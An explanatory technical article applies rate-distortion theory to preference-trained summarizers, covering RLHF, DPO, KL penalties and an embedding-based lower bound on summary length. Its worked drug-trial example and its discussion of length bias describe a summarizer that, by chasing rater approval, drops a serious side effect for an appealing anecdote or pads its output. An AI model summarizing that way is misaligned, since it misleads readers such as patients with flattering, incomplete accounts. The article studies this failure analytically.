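# Summarization as lossy compression: what preference-tuned summarizers keep and discard

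## Lossy compression, and how summarizers are trained on human preferences

Summarization resembles lossy compression, which shrinks photographs, music and video by permanently discarding some of the data, because a summary has to leave out part of the original text. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, describes how small a compressed version can be for a given amount of loss, but using it requires a definition of loss. Developers of automatic summarizers often don't define it. They collect judgments about which of two summaries people prefer, then train a language model to produce more of the preferred kind. Those preferences shape what the model learns to leave out.

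Little published work applies the theory of lossy compression directly to summarizers trained on human preferences. The theory's definitions and formulas are mathematical, so they hold regardless. But treating a preference score as an implicit measure of how much a summary loses is an interpretation, useful only to the extent that experiments support it.

Messaging apps usually apply lossy compression to photographs, re-encoding them as much smaller files. The eye resolves brightness more finely than colour, so common image formats store brightness in detail and colour coarsely. A file a tenth of the size can look almost the same. Nobody can recover the lost colour detail, but few viewers notice, because the engineers who designed the format chose what to drop based on evidence of how people see.

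### Rate, distortion and R(D)

The theory starts from a *source*, a random variable T that takes the value t with probability p(t). In summarization, t is a document, and a summarizer is a rule p(s|t) that gives the probability of producing summary s from document t.

The *entropy* of the source measures how uncertain someone is about t before reading anything:

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

Suppose a weather service issues one of four equally likely bulletins: dry and warm, dry and cold, wet and warm, or wet and cold. The entropy is 2 bits, the equivalent of two yes-or-no questions. *Mutual information* measures how much of that uncertainty the summary removes:

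I(S;T) = H(T) − H(T|S)

Here H(T|S) is the average uncertainty that remains after reading the summary. A one-word summary, "dry" or "wet", omits the temperature, so it carries 1 bit about the bulletin. Mutual information is zero exactly when summary and document are statistically independent, which is why *Source Coding Theory* (Gray, 1990) treats it as a measure of how much information two variables carry about each other.

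*Rate* is the size of the compressed version. The theory measures it in bits, while work on summaries usually measures it in words or tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) also allows pages or lines, provided the unit stays the same throughout. Measurements in bits and words can differ because a long summary that repeats itself has many words but little information.

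*Distortion*, written d(s,t), is a non-negative number that measures how much is lost when s replaces t. A farmer waiting to cut hay cares about rain, so d can be 0 when the summary correctly says "dry" or "wet" and 1 when it doesn't. By this measure, the one-word summary loses nothing. A gardener worried about frost would define d by temperature, and the same word, still at a rate of 1 bit, would be no better than a guess.

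The *rate-distortion function* puts these pieces together:

R(D) = min I(S;T) over all rules p(s|t), subject to E[d(S,T)] ≤ D

R(D) is the least information about the source that a summarizer can carry while keeping its average distortion at or below D. The bulletin has 2 bits of entropy, but R(0) is 1 bit for the farmer and 2 bits for a reader who needs both facts without error.

Tolerating some error lowers the rate a record needs. Suppose each day in a long record is independently wet or dry with equal probability, and distortion D is the share of days reported wrongly. An exact record takes 1 bit per day. Recording every second day and guessing the others halves the rate and gets about a quarter of all days wrong. The lowest possible rate for this source is R(D) = 1 − h(D), where h(D) = −D log₂ D − (1−D) log₂(1−D), so half a bit per day is enough to keep errors down to about 11% of days.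 At D = 0.5 the rate falls to zero, because writing "wet" every day is wrong about half the time. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) note in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* that, for any source, R(D) never rises as D grows and is convex, so each further unit of tolerated distortion reduces the rate by no more than the unit before.

Claude Shannon first defined this minimum in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon (1959) treated it more fully in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, for sources that emit letters from a finite alphabet. The 1959 paper measures distortion with a table whose entries give the penalty for reproducing letter i as letter j. Its central result is that no system can meet a distortion limit D at a rate below R(D), but codes can come arbitrarily close to that rate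 by encoding long enough blocks of letters at once.

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a fidelity criterion is a rule for judging how well a system reproduces its messages. The rule only has to rank systems, so that for any two, either one has higher fidelity or they tie. Shannon showed that, under broad assumptions about long messages, any reasonable ranking of this kind amounts to averaging some distance-like function between the message sent and the message received. For speech and music, Shannon suggested that the ear and brain determine this function implicitly, and that enough experiments could in principle reveal it.

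The mathematics therefore takes the distortion measure as given. Gray calls choosing one "a difficult and often controversial problem" and leaves it to psychophysical testing. Ideally a measure would match people's sense of quality and be easy to analyse and compute, but Gray observes that one measure rarely does all three. Squared error, probably the most common measure, is large when a system reproduces a speech recording perfectly but with a delay, even though the listener hears the same speech.

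### A summary has no decoder

A compressed photograph must be decoded before anyone can view it. Engineers measure distortion by comparing the decoded picture with the original, and they measure size on the compressed file. The bits in that file can be arranged in any way that the decoder can reverse. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, point out that summaries do not have this separation. Length and loss are both measured on the summary itself, so its exact form matters as well as its size.

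A person reads the summary directly and fills the gaps from background knowledge. Anyone who follows football knows from "lost on penalties" that the match ended level, although the words do not state it. Someone who has never watched a match learns less from the same phrase. The loss in a summary therefore depends partly on the reader. It also depends on the order of the facts, since two summaries with the same facts and the same length can leave different impressions if one opens with a fact that the other puts in its last clause. A fully adequate d(s,t) would have to reflect what readers believe after reading the summary, and nobody has a formula for that.

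Researchers have used proxies for summary quality such as ROUGE, a long-established score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) cite repeated criticism that ROUGE tracks human judgment poorly. Working at OpenAI, they instead asked people which summaries of Reddit posts were better and trained a model on the answers.

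### From comparisons to a trained summarizer

The general procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It begins with a language model that has already learned to predict the next token across a large body of text. Developers fine-tune this model on documents paired with good summaries, raising the probability it assigns to each example. The resulting supervised model can already summarize, but as Stiennon and colleagues explain, its training objective does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms.

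Comparisons are meant to supply that distinction. Labelers read a document and two candidate summaries, often drawn from the supervised model, and pick the better one. Each judgment produces a triple of the document t, the preferred summary s⁺ and the rejected summary s⁻. In this basic form, the data record the choice but not the reasons for it. The triple is the same whether the labeler rejected a summary because it missed the main point or because it read awkwardly.

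A *reward model* r(t,s) then turns the choices into scores. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from a supervised model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) gives in the form now standard for language models:

P(s₁ preferred to s₂ | t) = σ(r(t,s₁) − r(t,s₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

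Two summaries with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. With a 1-point lead, the higher-scoring summary should win about 73% of comparisons, and with a 2-point lead, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(r(t,s⁺) − r(t,s⁻)).

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every summary of a document would leave each prediction unchanged, so a score of zero has no natural meaning and does not indicate that a summary lost nothing. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by convention, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged 0. The formula also assumes a single scoring function behind the choices. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as the underlying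 reward function of an expert annotator. One function therefore has to represent all the labelers, even when they want different things from a summary.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. Left alone, this process can drift towards strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, normally the supervised one. The summarizer π is trained to maximize

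E[r(t,s)] − β KL(π(·|t) ‖ π₀(·|t))

The KL divergence is the average of log[π(s|t)/π₀(s|t)] over summaries that π writes. If the new model is eight times as likely as the old one to write a particular summary, and β is 0.1, that summary's score drops by 0.1 × ln 8, or about 0.21. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty makes the model less likely to collapse onto a single kind of output, and it keeps summaries close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more trustworthy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes β as controlling how far the optimizer can move from its starting point to increase reward, with larger values holding it closer. The penalty is needed because the reward is, in Lambert's view, at best a proxy for what people want.

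The model receives a single reward for the whole summary, so if a summary omits an important fact and still scores well, the reward doesn't identify the omission. The model can learn to include the fact only if summaries that contain it tend to score higher than those without it. The learned reward takes the place of the explicit distortion measure in rate-distortion theory.

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues introduced a route that needs no separate reward model, *direct preference optimization* or DPO. The reasoning, which *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) outlines, starts from the fact that the penalized objective above has a known best solution for any reward: π(s|t) is proportional to π₀(s|t) × exp(r(t,s)/β). Solving for the reward gives

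r(t,s) = β log[π(s|t)/π₀(s|t)] + a term that depends only on t

The Bradley-Terry model compares two summaries of the same document, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the two language models and the recorded choices:

−log σ(β log[π(s⁺|t)/π₀(s⁺|t)] − β log[π(s⁻|t)/π₀(s⁻|t)])

Minimizing the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. Lambert describes DPO as solving the same optimization problem as RLHF with fewer components. DPO still has a reward, implicit in the ratio between the trained model's probabilities and the reference model's.

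Either method can use choices made by LLM judges, which are language models that compare summaries in place of people. Researchers also use these judges to evaluate finished summarizers, so a bias in the judge can affect both what a summarizer learns and how well it scores.

Few people now use a model trained only to summarize. They ask a general assistant, and preference training is only one stage in making it. Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as the product of many rounds of training, including reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. If an assistant often drops caveats, the cause could therefore be the preference stage, the supervised examples, or the original training text. A test of the finished assistant shows only that it drops caveats, but comparing the same model before and after preference training can help separate these explanations.

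Three patterns are worth examining. *Length bias* means favouring a longer summary by more than its extra content is worth, which pushes the summarizer towards a higher rate than the reader needs. *Omission of unwelcome content* means leaving out a side effect, caveat or failure that the summary had room for, and using the space for something more agreeable. *Selective emphasis* means that the order and wording of a summary steer the reader towards some of the main points and away from others. Even a careful fact-check can miss this, because every statement may be true and the main points may all be present.

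## One trial report summarized twice: by a distortion measure and by a learned reward

An invented example shows how a learned reward changes what a summary leaves out. A report on a drug trial contains four facts, each taking 10 words to state. A fact's importance is how much it matters to a patient deciding whether to take the drug. Its appeal is how many points it adds to a summary's score under a reward model trained on raters' choices.

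| Fact | Importance to the reader | Appeal to raters |
|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | 5 | 5 |
| Serious side effect | 4 | 1 |
| Trial design | 2 | 2 |
| A patient's story | 0.5 | 3 |

The distortion d(s,t) of a summary is the total importance of the facts it omits, so an empty summary has a distortion of 11.5 and a complete one has 0. The reward r(t,s) is the total appeal of the facts the summary contains. Adding up separate facts is a simplification, since raters also react to order and wording. The exact numbers don't matter much, as long as raters like the story more than its importance warrants and the side effect less.

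With room for 20 words, the lowest-distortion summary states the benefit and the side effect, and has a loss of 2.5. The highest-reward summary states the benefit and tells the patient's story. Its loss is 6 because it omits the side effect and the trial design.

| Length | Lowest-distortion summary | Loss | Highest-reward summary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | Benefit | 6.5 | Benefit | 6.5 |
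| 20 words | Benefit, side effect | 2.5 | Benefit, story | 6 |
| 30 words | Benefit, side effect, design | 0.5 | Benefit, story, design | 4 |
| 40 words | All four | 0 | All four | 0 |

At both 20 and 30 words, the highest-reward summary loses 3.5 more than the lowest-distortion summary of the same length. This is *selection error*, keeping less important content in place of more important content at a given length. The highest-reward summary at 30 words even loses more than the lowest-distortion summary at 20. At 40 words everything fits and the error disappears, so testing only at that length would show no difference between the two summarizers.

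The lowest-distortion and highest-reward summaries differ again when they are cut from 40 words to 30. The first loses the patient's story, which adds 0.5 to the distortion, while the second loses the side effect, which adds 4.

Some common checks would not detect this difference. Both 20-word summaries are faithful, since the report supports every statement in them. Each contains two of the four facts, so both are 50% complete by a simple count. Weighting the facts by importance gives 78% for the lowest-distortion summary and 48% for the highest-reward one.

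A reward can select the right content even if its scores don't equal the facts' importance. When all facts are the same length, only their ranking matters. Appeal scores of 50, 3, 2 and 1, in the order of the first table, would produce the lowest-distortion summary at every length, although they greatly exaggerate the importance of the benefit. When facts differ in length, the sizes of the scores also matter, because one long fact may take the space of two short ones that are worth more together.

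### Two exponential solutions

Language models usually sample a summary from a probability distribution instead of always producing the best-scoring one. Rate-distortion theory and KL-penalized training each have an exact formula for the best distribution, and the two formulas look very similar.

To find a point on the rate-distortion function, put a price λ on distortion and minimize I(S;T) + λE[d(S,T)]. Let q(s|t) be the summarizer, and let q(s) be how often it writes summary s over all documents. If q(s) is held fixed for the moment, each document t can be treated separately, and the quantity to minimize is

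Σ q(s|t) [ln(q(s|t)/q(s)) + λ d(s,t)], summed over summaries s

The probabilities for each document must sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to q(s|t) to zero under that condition gives

ln(q(s|t)/q(s)) + λ d(s,t) + (a term that depends only on t) = 0

and therefore

q(s|t) = q(s) exp(−λ d(s,t)) / Z(t)

where Z(t) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The summarizer starts from its overall habits, q(s), and makes each summary exponentially less likely the more it would lose from this particular document. Because q(s) must also equal the average of q(s|t) over all documents, programs usually find the solution by updating the two in turn until they agree.

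*Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) derives this solution for a source of independent yes-or-no symbols, like the record of wet and dry days in the previous section. The value of λ is the steepness of the R(D) curve. For the weather record it equals log₂((1−D)/D), which is about 3 when 11% of days are wrong. At that point, tolerating one more wrong day in a hundred saves about 0.03 bits per day.

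The corresponding solution for KL-penalized training is the formula from which DPO starts. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by setting a derivative to zero in the same way:

π(s|t) = π₀(s|t) exp(r(t,s)/β) / Z(t)

with the reference model π₀ in place of q(s), and a different Z(t). *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that this is the only optimal model when the set of possible outputs is finite. On the training objective, any other model μ falls short of it by exactly β times the KL divergence from μ to the optimal π. Both solutions have what physicists call a Gibbs form, a starting distribution multiplied by an exponential. Krishnamachari uses that name for the rate-distortion solution, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses it for the KL-penalized one.

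The trial report has six possible 20-word summaries, one for each pair of facts. Suppose q(s) and π₀(s|t) both give the six pairs equal probability, and λ and β are both 1. q(s) would be even if different kinds of fact were important in different trials, so that the summarizer wrote every pair equally often overall.

| Pair of facts | Distortion | Probability under the distortion measure | Reward | Probability under the reward |
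|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, side effect | 2.5 | 81% | 6 | 9% |
| Benefit, design | 4.5 | 11% | 7 | 23% |
| Side effect, design | 5.5 | 4% | 3 | under 1% |
| Benefit, story | 6 | 2% | 8 | 63% |
| Side effect, story | 7 | 1% | 4 | 1% |
| Design, story | 9 | under 1% | 5 | 3% |

The average loss is about 3.0 under the distortion measure and 5.5 under the reward. Sampling makes the choice of summary less deterministic, but the side effect still appears in about 86% of summaries under the distortion measure and 10% under the reward.

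A real reference model would write some pairs more often than others. One trained on good summaries might write the benefit and side effect 20 times as often as the benefit and story. The reward is 2 points higher for the pair with the story, which multiplies that pair's odds by exp(2/β). With β at 1, that factor is about 7, so the benefit and side effect remain the more common pair. With β at 0.5, the factor is about 55, so the benefit and story become more common. How much damage the reward does therefore depends on the reference model and the strength of the penalty.

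### What the KL penalty measures

If λ = 1/β and d = −r, the exponential parts of the two solutions are identical. The rate-distortion solution multiplies this part by q(s), which is the same for every document, while the solution for KL-penalized training multiplies it by π₀(s|t), which depends on the document because the supervised model takes the whole text as input.

This changes the meaning of the penalty. Consider first a fixed distribution q(s) that ignores the document, and a summarizer p(s|t) whose average output over all documents is p_S(s). The logarithm inside the KL divergence splits into two parts:

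ln(p(s|t)/q(s)) = ln(p(s|t)/p_S(s)) + ln(p_S(s)/q(s))

Averaging both sides over documents and summaries gives

average KL(p(·|t) ‖ q) = I(S;T) + KL(p_S ‖ q)

The last term is never negative, so a KL penalty towards a fixed distribution q is at least as large as the information the summary keeps about the source. The two are equal when q is the summarizer's average output, because the last term is then zero.

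Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019), in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning*, use this result in reinforcement learning. They study an agent that maximizes reward while keeping the mutual information between its situation and its action below a limit. For single decisions, they describe the problem as equivalent to rate-distortion theory, because the agent has to discard whatever has little effect on its reward. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) works in the other direction, replacing a penalty on information with a KL penalty towards a default policy. Its derivation assumes that the default policy has no information about the current situation, whereas a supervised summarizer has all of that information.

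Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar (2025), in *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One*, apply the idea to language models. They replace the reference model with a distribution over answers that ignores the prompt, and optimize that distribution during training. The penalty then becomes mutual information, and the objective becomes a rate-distortion problem. To recover ordinary DPO, however, they set that distribution equal to the usual reference model, which depends on the prompt, so the penalty no longer reduces to mutual information.

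In a simpler set of trials, half succeed and half fail, and each summary is a single word, "worked" or "failed". The reference model gives the correct word 90% of the time. The table compares three possible summarizers, with all quantities in bits.

| Summarizer | Information about the result, I(S;T) | KL from the reference model | KL from a fixed 50–50 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference model, unchanged | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
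| Always correct | 1 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Always "worked" | 0 | 1.74 | 1 |

The summarizer that always writes "worked" carries no information about the result, so its rate in rate-distortion theory is zero. In KL-penalized training it has by far the largest penalty, because the reference model rarely writes "worked" about a failed trial. The unchanged reference model carries about half a bit and has no penalty. By the identity, the full bit in the last column for the summarizer that always writes "worked" comes from the term KL(p_S ‖ q), and it would disappear if q also put all its probability on "worked".

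The coefficient β therefore sets how strongly the trained model is penalized for moving away from the reference model. It doesn't penalize each bit of information kept or directly limit length. If the reference model writes 200-word summaries, the trained model can write them too without penalty. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems in 2026 still use this kind of KL penalty. Developers use it to keep the model where the reward can be trusted, which doesn't require a summary to limit how much information it keeps.

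### Every bounded reward has a matching distortion measure

The mismatch between q(s) and π₀(s|t) is a matter of mathematics, and training could remove it by using a different penalty. A more basic difficulty concerns d itself. If the scores for a document have a highest value, subtracting each score from that value gives

d_r(s,t) = max r(t,s′) − r(t,s), with the maximum taken over all allowed summaries s′

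The result is never negative, and it is zero for the summary with the highest score, so it qualifies as a distortion measure. Substituting it into the training solution leaves the solution unchanged, because the maximum depends only on the document and cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to 1. Among 20-word summaries of the trial report, d_r is 0, meaning no loss, for the one that includes the benefit and the story but omits the side effect, and 2 for the one that includes the benefit and the side effect.

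Comparisons between summaries can't reveal the problem, because they don't fix the reward's zero point. Adding the same amount to every score for a document leaves the comparisons unchanged, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it also leaves the optimal model under KL-penalized training unchanged. The amount cancels in the subtraction that defines d_r, so d_r doesn't change either. The best-scoring summary available therefore has a d_r of zero, even if every allowed summary of the document is poor. Under the original d, even the best 20-word summary of the trial report has a loss of 2.5.

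The difficulty extends beyond summarizers trained on a reward. In *To Code, or Not to Code*, Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli (2003) study when a communication system performs as well as theory allows. They observe that engineers usually fix a distortion measure and then look for the best system, which is often hard to compute. Finding the distortion measures that make an existing system optimal is easy, because a formula gives them. They credit this result to an earlier work, which included it as a problem without an explicit proof.

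The formula follows from the rate-distortion solution above. Bayes' rule turns q(s|t) into p(t|s), the probability that the source was document t after someone has read summary s. Solving for the distortion then gives

d(s,t) = −c log p(t|s) + d₀(t)

where c is any positive number and d₀(t) is any function of the document. A distortion measure has to be non-negative, and a suitable d₀ takes care of that. In the version with one-word summaries, suppose a summarizer reports the wrong result 90% of the time. With c = 1, base-2 logarithms and d₀ = 0, calling a successful trial "worked" has a distortion of 3.32, while calling it "failed" has a distortion of only 0.15. Under that measure, no other summarizer carrying the same 0.53 bits achieves a lower average distortion. The measure simply treats correct reports as errors.

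Nearly any summarizer compresses text optimally under some distortion measure, so the claim that a particular one does means very little. The claim that preference training minimizes an implicit distortion also means very little if only the preferences define that distortion.

One could still reasonably accept the learned reward. Shannon expected experiments with listeners to reveal the right distortion measure for speech and music, and asking people to compare summaries looks like the same kind of experiment. If raters consistently prefer the patient's story, the story may matter more than its rating in the importance column suggests. This argument holds for some uses, such as summaries read for entertainment, because readers are good judges of whether a summary entertained them.

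The analogy fails when an omission causes harm after the reading. A listener loses nothing if they can't hear that a frequency is missing, but a patient can still suffer from a side effect even if they don't notice that the summary left it out. In this case, a measure of the rater's satisfaction can't substitute for a measure of the reader's loss without evidence that the two agree.

The comparison is informative when d is defined independently of the reward. In the four-fact example, importance comes from the patient's decision about the drug, so the claim that the highest-reward summary loses 6 where 2.5 was possible could have been false. If raters had ranked the facts in the same order as patients, the two columns of losses would have matched at every length.

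An independent d still involves judgment. A statistician reviewing the trial might give its design an importance of 5 instead of 2, and would then choose the benefit and the design for a 20-word summary. The patient would pair the benefit with a different fact. Each can justify the choice by naming a decision that depends on the chosen fact. Under both sets of weights, the patient's story is the first fact to cut.

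### Adding length to the reward

A reward can also be wrong about length while being right about content. Suppose raters' scores follow the true distortion but include a bonus of α points per word:

r(t,s) = −d(s,t) + αL(s)

where L(s) is the number of words in the summary. Reading takes time, so suppose each word also costs the reader c points. The best summary for the reader minimizes d + cL. A summarizer that maximizes the reward minus the same cost per word will instead minimize

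d + (c − α)L

The bonus cancels part of the penalty on length. If the penalty c is 0.3 per word, a 10-word fact is worth including only if its importance is above 3, and the best summary of the trial report contains the benefit and the side effect. A bonus of α = 0.2 reduces the net penalty to 0.1 per word, so any 10-word fact with an importance above 1 is worth including. The summarizer then adds the trial design and stops at 30 words.

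| Length | Loss, d | Cost to the reader, d + 0.3L | Quantity minimized in training, d + 0.1L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 6.5 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 20 words | 2.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 30 words | 0.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| 40 words | 0 | 12 | 4 |

Distortion has fallen from 2.5 to 0.5, but the reader is worse off once length is counted, because the extra 10 words add 3 points for length and remove only 2 points of distortion. The summarizer has not become better at choosing content. Two summaries of the same length get the same bonus, so at each length the summarizer picks the same facts as it would with no bonus. The operational curve, which plots distortion against length, is therefore unchanged, and the bonus has only moved the operating point (the summarizer's default length and distortion) along it.

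If α is larger than c, the net penalty per word is negative. Forty words are enough to cover all the information in the trial report, but each repeated word after that still raises the score. Under the Bradley-Terry model with α = 0.2, a rater would choose a summary with 10 words of repetition over the same summary without them about 88% of the time.

In KL-penalized training the bonus has another reading. Putting this reward into the exponential solution gives

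π(s|t) ∝ [π₀(s|t) exp(αL(s)/β)] × exp(−d(s,t)/β)

The part in square brackets acts as a new reference model that gives long summaries higher probability. With α = 0.2 and β = 1, each additional 10 words multiplies a summary's odds by about 7. Tutunov and colleagues show that the same algebra can also correct for length. R-DPO, a variant of DPO, adds a length term to the training loss to discourage excessively long answers. In their framework, this is equivalent to dividing the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with length.

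Comparison data may not show how much of a preference comes from the length bonus. Longer summaries usually contain more facts, so a rater who picks the longer one might want the extra content or might just favour length. Stiennon and colleagues note that the right length depends on how the reader weighs conciseness against coverage. Pairs that differ in length but not in content would separate a preference for length from a preference for content, as would pairs of equal length with different facts.

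A length bonus can also hide a selection error. Suppose the reward uses the original appeal scores and adds a bonus large enough to push the summarizer to 40 words. All four facts then fit and the loss is zero. Someone comparing this output with a careful 20-word summary, which has a loss of 2.5, would conclude that the reward-trained summarizer is more complete. If it were also limited to 20 words, it would drop the side effect and its loss would rise to 6.

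## A lower bound on summaries computed from text embeddings

The drug-trial report had only four facts, so its lowest possible loss at each length was easy to find. Nobody can list every way to summarize a real news article, but in January 2025 Arda and Yener proposed a way to calculate how short summaries can be, on average, while keeping distortion below a chosen level. Their theorem applies to any distortion measure, but their estimate for news articles depends on their choice of measure, the distance between text embeddings.

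### A rate-distortion function for summaries

Arda and Yener measure rate as the length of the summary divided by the length of the text, so a 100-token summary of a 1,000-token article has a rate of 0.1. They define the *summarizer rate-distortion function* as

R_S(D) = min I(T;S | ℓ(T)) / L̄ over all rules p(s|t), subject to E[d(S,T)] ≤ D

where ℓ(T) is the length of the text and L̄ is the average length of all texts. The logarithms use the size of the alphabet as their base, which expresses information in letters instead of bits. With an alphabet of 30,000 tokens, for example, one token can carry at most about 14.9 bits. Dividing by L̄ turns the result into a proportion of the text, the same unit as the rate.

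Ordinary R(D) uses I(S;T), without the condition on length. Summaries need the condition because a fixed rate gives a long article more room than a short one, so the number of possible summaries depends on the article's length. The condition also leaves out whatever the summary reveals about that length:

I(T;S) = I(T;S | ℓ(T)) + I(ℓ(T);S)

If a summarizer always works at a rate of 0.1, a reader can infer from a 100-token summary that the article had about 1,000 tokens. R_S(D) doesn't include this length information in what the summary has to convey.

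Arda and Yener illustrate the definition with four equally likely texts, 0000, 0010, 0110 and 0111, and four allowed summaries. The table gives the distortion for each pairing of text and summary.

| Summary | Text 0000 | Text 0010 | Text 0110 | Text 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 110 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Each of the four texts has one perfect summary. These summaries are 1, 2, 3 and 3 letters long, an average of 2.25 letters for a four-letter text, or a rate of 0.56. Two other summarizers save space by accepting some loss.

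| Summarizer | Average distortion | Rate | Lower bound R_S(D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perfect summary for each text | 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| "111" for 0111, "0" for the rest | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.12 |
| Always "0" | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

A summarizer with zero distortion has to distinguish four equally likely texts, which takes 2 bits. That is half the length of a four-letter text, so the first bound is 0.50. A summary that is always "0" carries no information, so its bound is zero, but it is still one letter long.

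An engineer compressing files can close gaps like those between the last two columns by recoding many files together, but a summary has no decoder to undo the recoding. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound but doesn't guarantee that any summarizer can reach it.

### Why no summarizer can beat the bound

The proof counts the summaries available to a summarizer that works at rate R on n independent texts. The n summaries together have at most R times as many letters as the texts. A string of k letters has at most k letters' worth of entropy, so the entropy of all the summaries is on average at most nL̄R.

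The summaries can't carry more information about the texts than their own entropy. Because the texts are independent, this information is at least the sum of what each summary carries about its own text. By the definition of R_S, a summary with average distortion Dᵢ must carry at least L̄R_S(Dᵢ). R_S is convex, so the average of these n minimums is at least the minimum at the average distortion, which gives

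nL̄R ≥ nL̄R_S(D), and therefore R ≥ R_S(D)

The count treats the n summaries as one continuous string, which works only if a reader can tell from the string alone where each summary ends. This is possible in the four-string example because no allowed summary is the beginning of another. If the allowed summaries were instead 0, 1, 00 and 01, each on its own page, a summarizer could identify all four texts with an average of 1.5 letters, a rate of 0.375, which is below the supposed minimum of 0.50. The rate can be this low because the length of each summary also carries information, which the count leaves out. Including an end marker in each summary's length solves the problem, and one more token makes little difference to a summary of several dozen.

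### The Blahut-Arimoto procedure

The middle bound in the table, 0.12, is harder to calculate. Arda and Yener adapt a procedure that Blahut and Arimoto published separately in 1972. The procedure searches for the exponential solution from the previous section.

1. Choose a price λ on distortion, and give every summary some positive starting probability r(s).
2. For each text, calculate q(s|t) = r(s) exp(−λd(s,t)) / Z(t), where Z(t) makes the probabilities sum to 1.
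3. Replace r(s) with the average of q(s|t) over all texts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until r(s) stops changing, then calculate the distortion and the information. These give one point on the curve, and other values of λ give the rest.

When texts differ in length, the procedure keeps a separate r(s) for each length.

In the four-string example with λ = ln 2, each unit of distortion halves a summary's weight, and r(s) starts at 25% for each summary. For the text 0111, the distortions of 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the four summaries probabilities of 7%, 13%, 27% and 53%. Averaging over all four texts changes r(s) to 36%, 27%, 22% and 15%. After many rounds, r(s) settles at about 48%, 25%, 26% and 1%. The summary "111" almost disappears because "110" has a distortion of only 1 on the text 0111 and is already used for another text. The resulting distortion is 0.78 at 0.45 bits per text, or a rate of 0.11.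 A slightly higher λ gives the table's entry for a distortion of 0.75.

The procedure can't be applied directly to news because it requires the probability of every text and the distortion of every possible summary. With an alphabet of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁴⁷ different strings of 100 tokens.

### From four strings to 11,490 articles

Arda and Yener avoid listing strings by replacing each text with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a neural network calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distortion of a summary is the squared distance between its embedding and the article's, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. They assume that the embeddings of articles of a given length follow a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. Under that assumption, a known method called *reverse water-filling*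 gives the rate-distortion function.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, which varied independently with variances of 16, 4 and 1. Someone who knew nothing about an article would guess the average for each number and have a total expected squared error of 21. For a Gaussian number with variance v, reducing the expected squared error to e takes ½ log₂(v/e) bits, so each extra bit divides the error by four. The most efficient way to reduce the total is to set one ceiling c on the error in every number and use bits only for numbers whose variance exceeds c.

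| Ceiling c | Error in each number | Total distortion | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16, 4, 1 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

The name comes from picturing c as a water level. Numbers whose variance is below that level get no bits, and in this table the third number never gets any.

The numbers in a real embedding vary together, so the method first finds directions that vary independently. Their variances are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The method then converts the total number of bits into a share of the average text length. Arda and Yener used BGE-M3, an embedding model that represents a text with 1,024 numbers, on the 11,490 news articles in the CNN/DailyMail test set. These articles average 965 tokens and contain about 30,000 distinct tokens in all. One bit for each of the 1,024 directions would equal the information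 in about 69 tokens, or 7% of an average article.

They sorted the articles by length into four groups of about 2,800 each and estimated a covariance matrix for each group. The largest eigenvalues were nearly the same in all four, so a single group would have given a similar curve. They then ran three summarizers at target rates between 1% and 50% and plotted the operational curve of each. Two of the models, one from Facebook and one from Google, had been fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail and performed about equally well. A second Google model, fine-tuned on a different dataset, did worse. The computed curve was a plausible lower bound for all three.

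The bound fails at very low distortion. Describing a continuous number with no error takes infinitely many bits, so the computed rate goes to infinity as distortion approaches zero. But a summarizer that returns the article unchanged has zero distortion at a rate of 1. Arda and Yener acknowledge that the curve is less accurate at low distortion.

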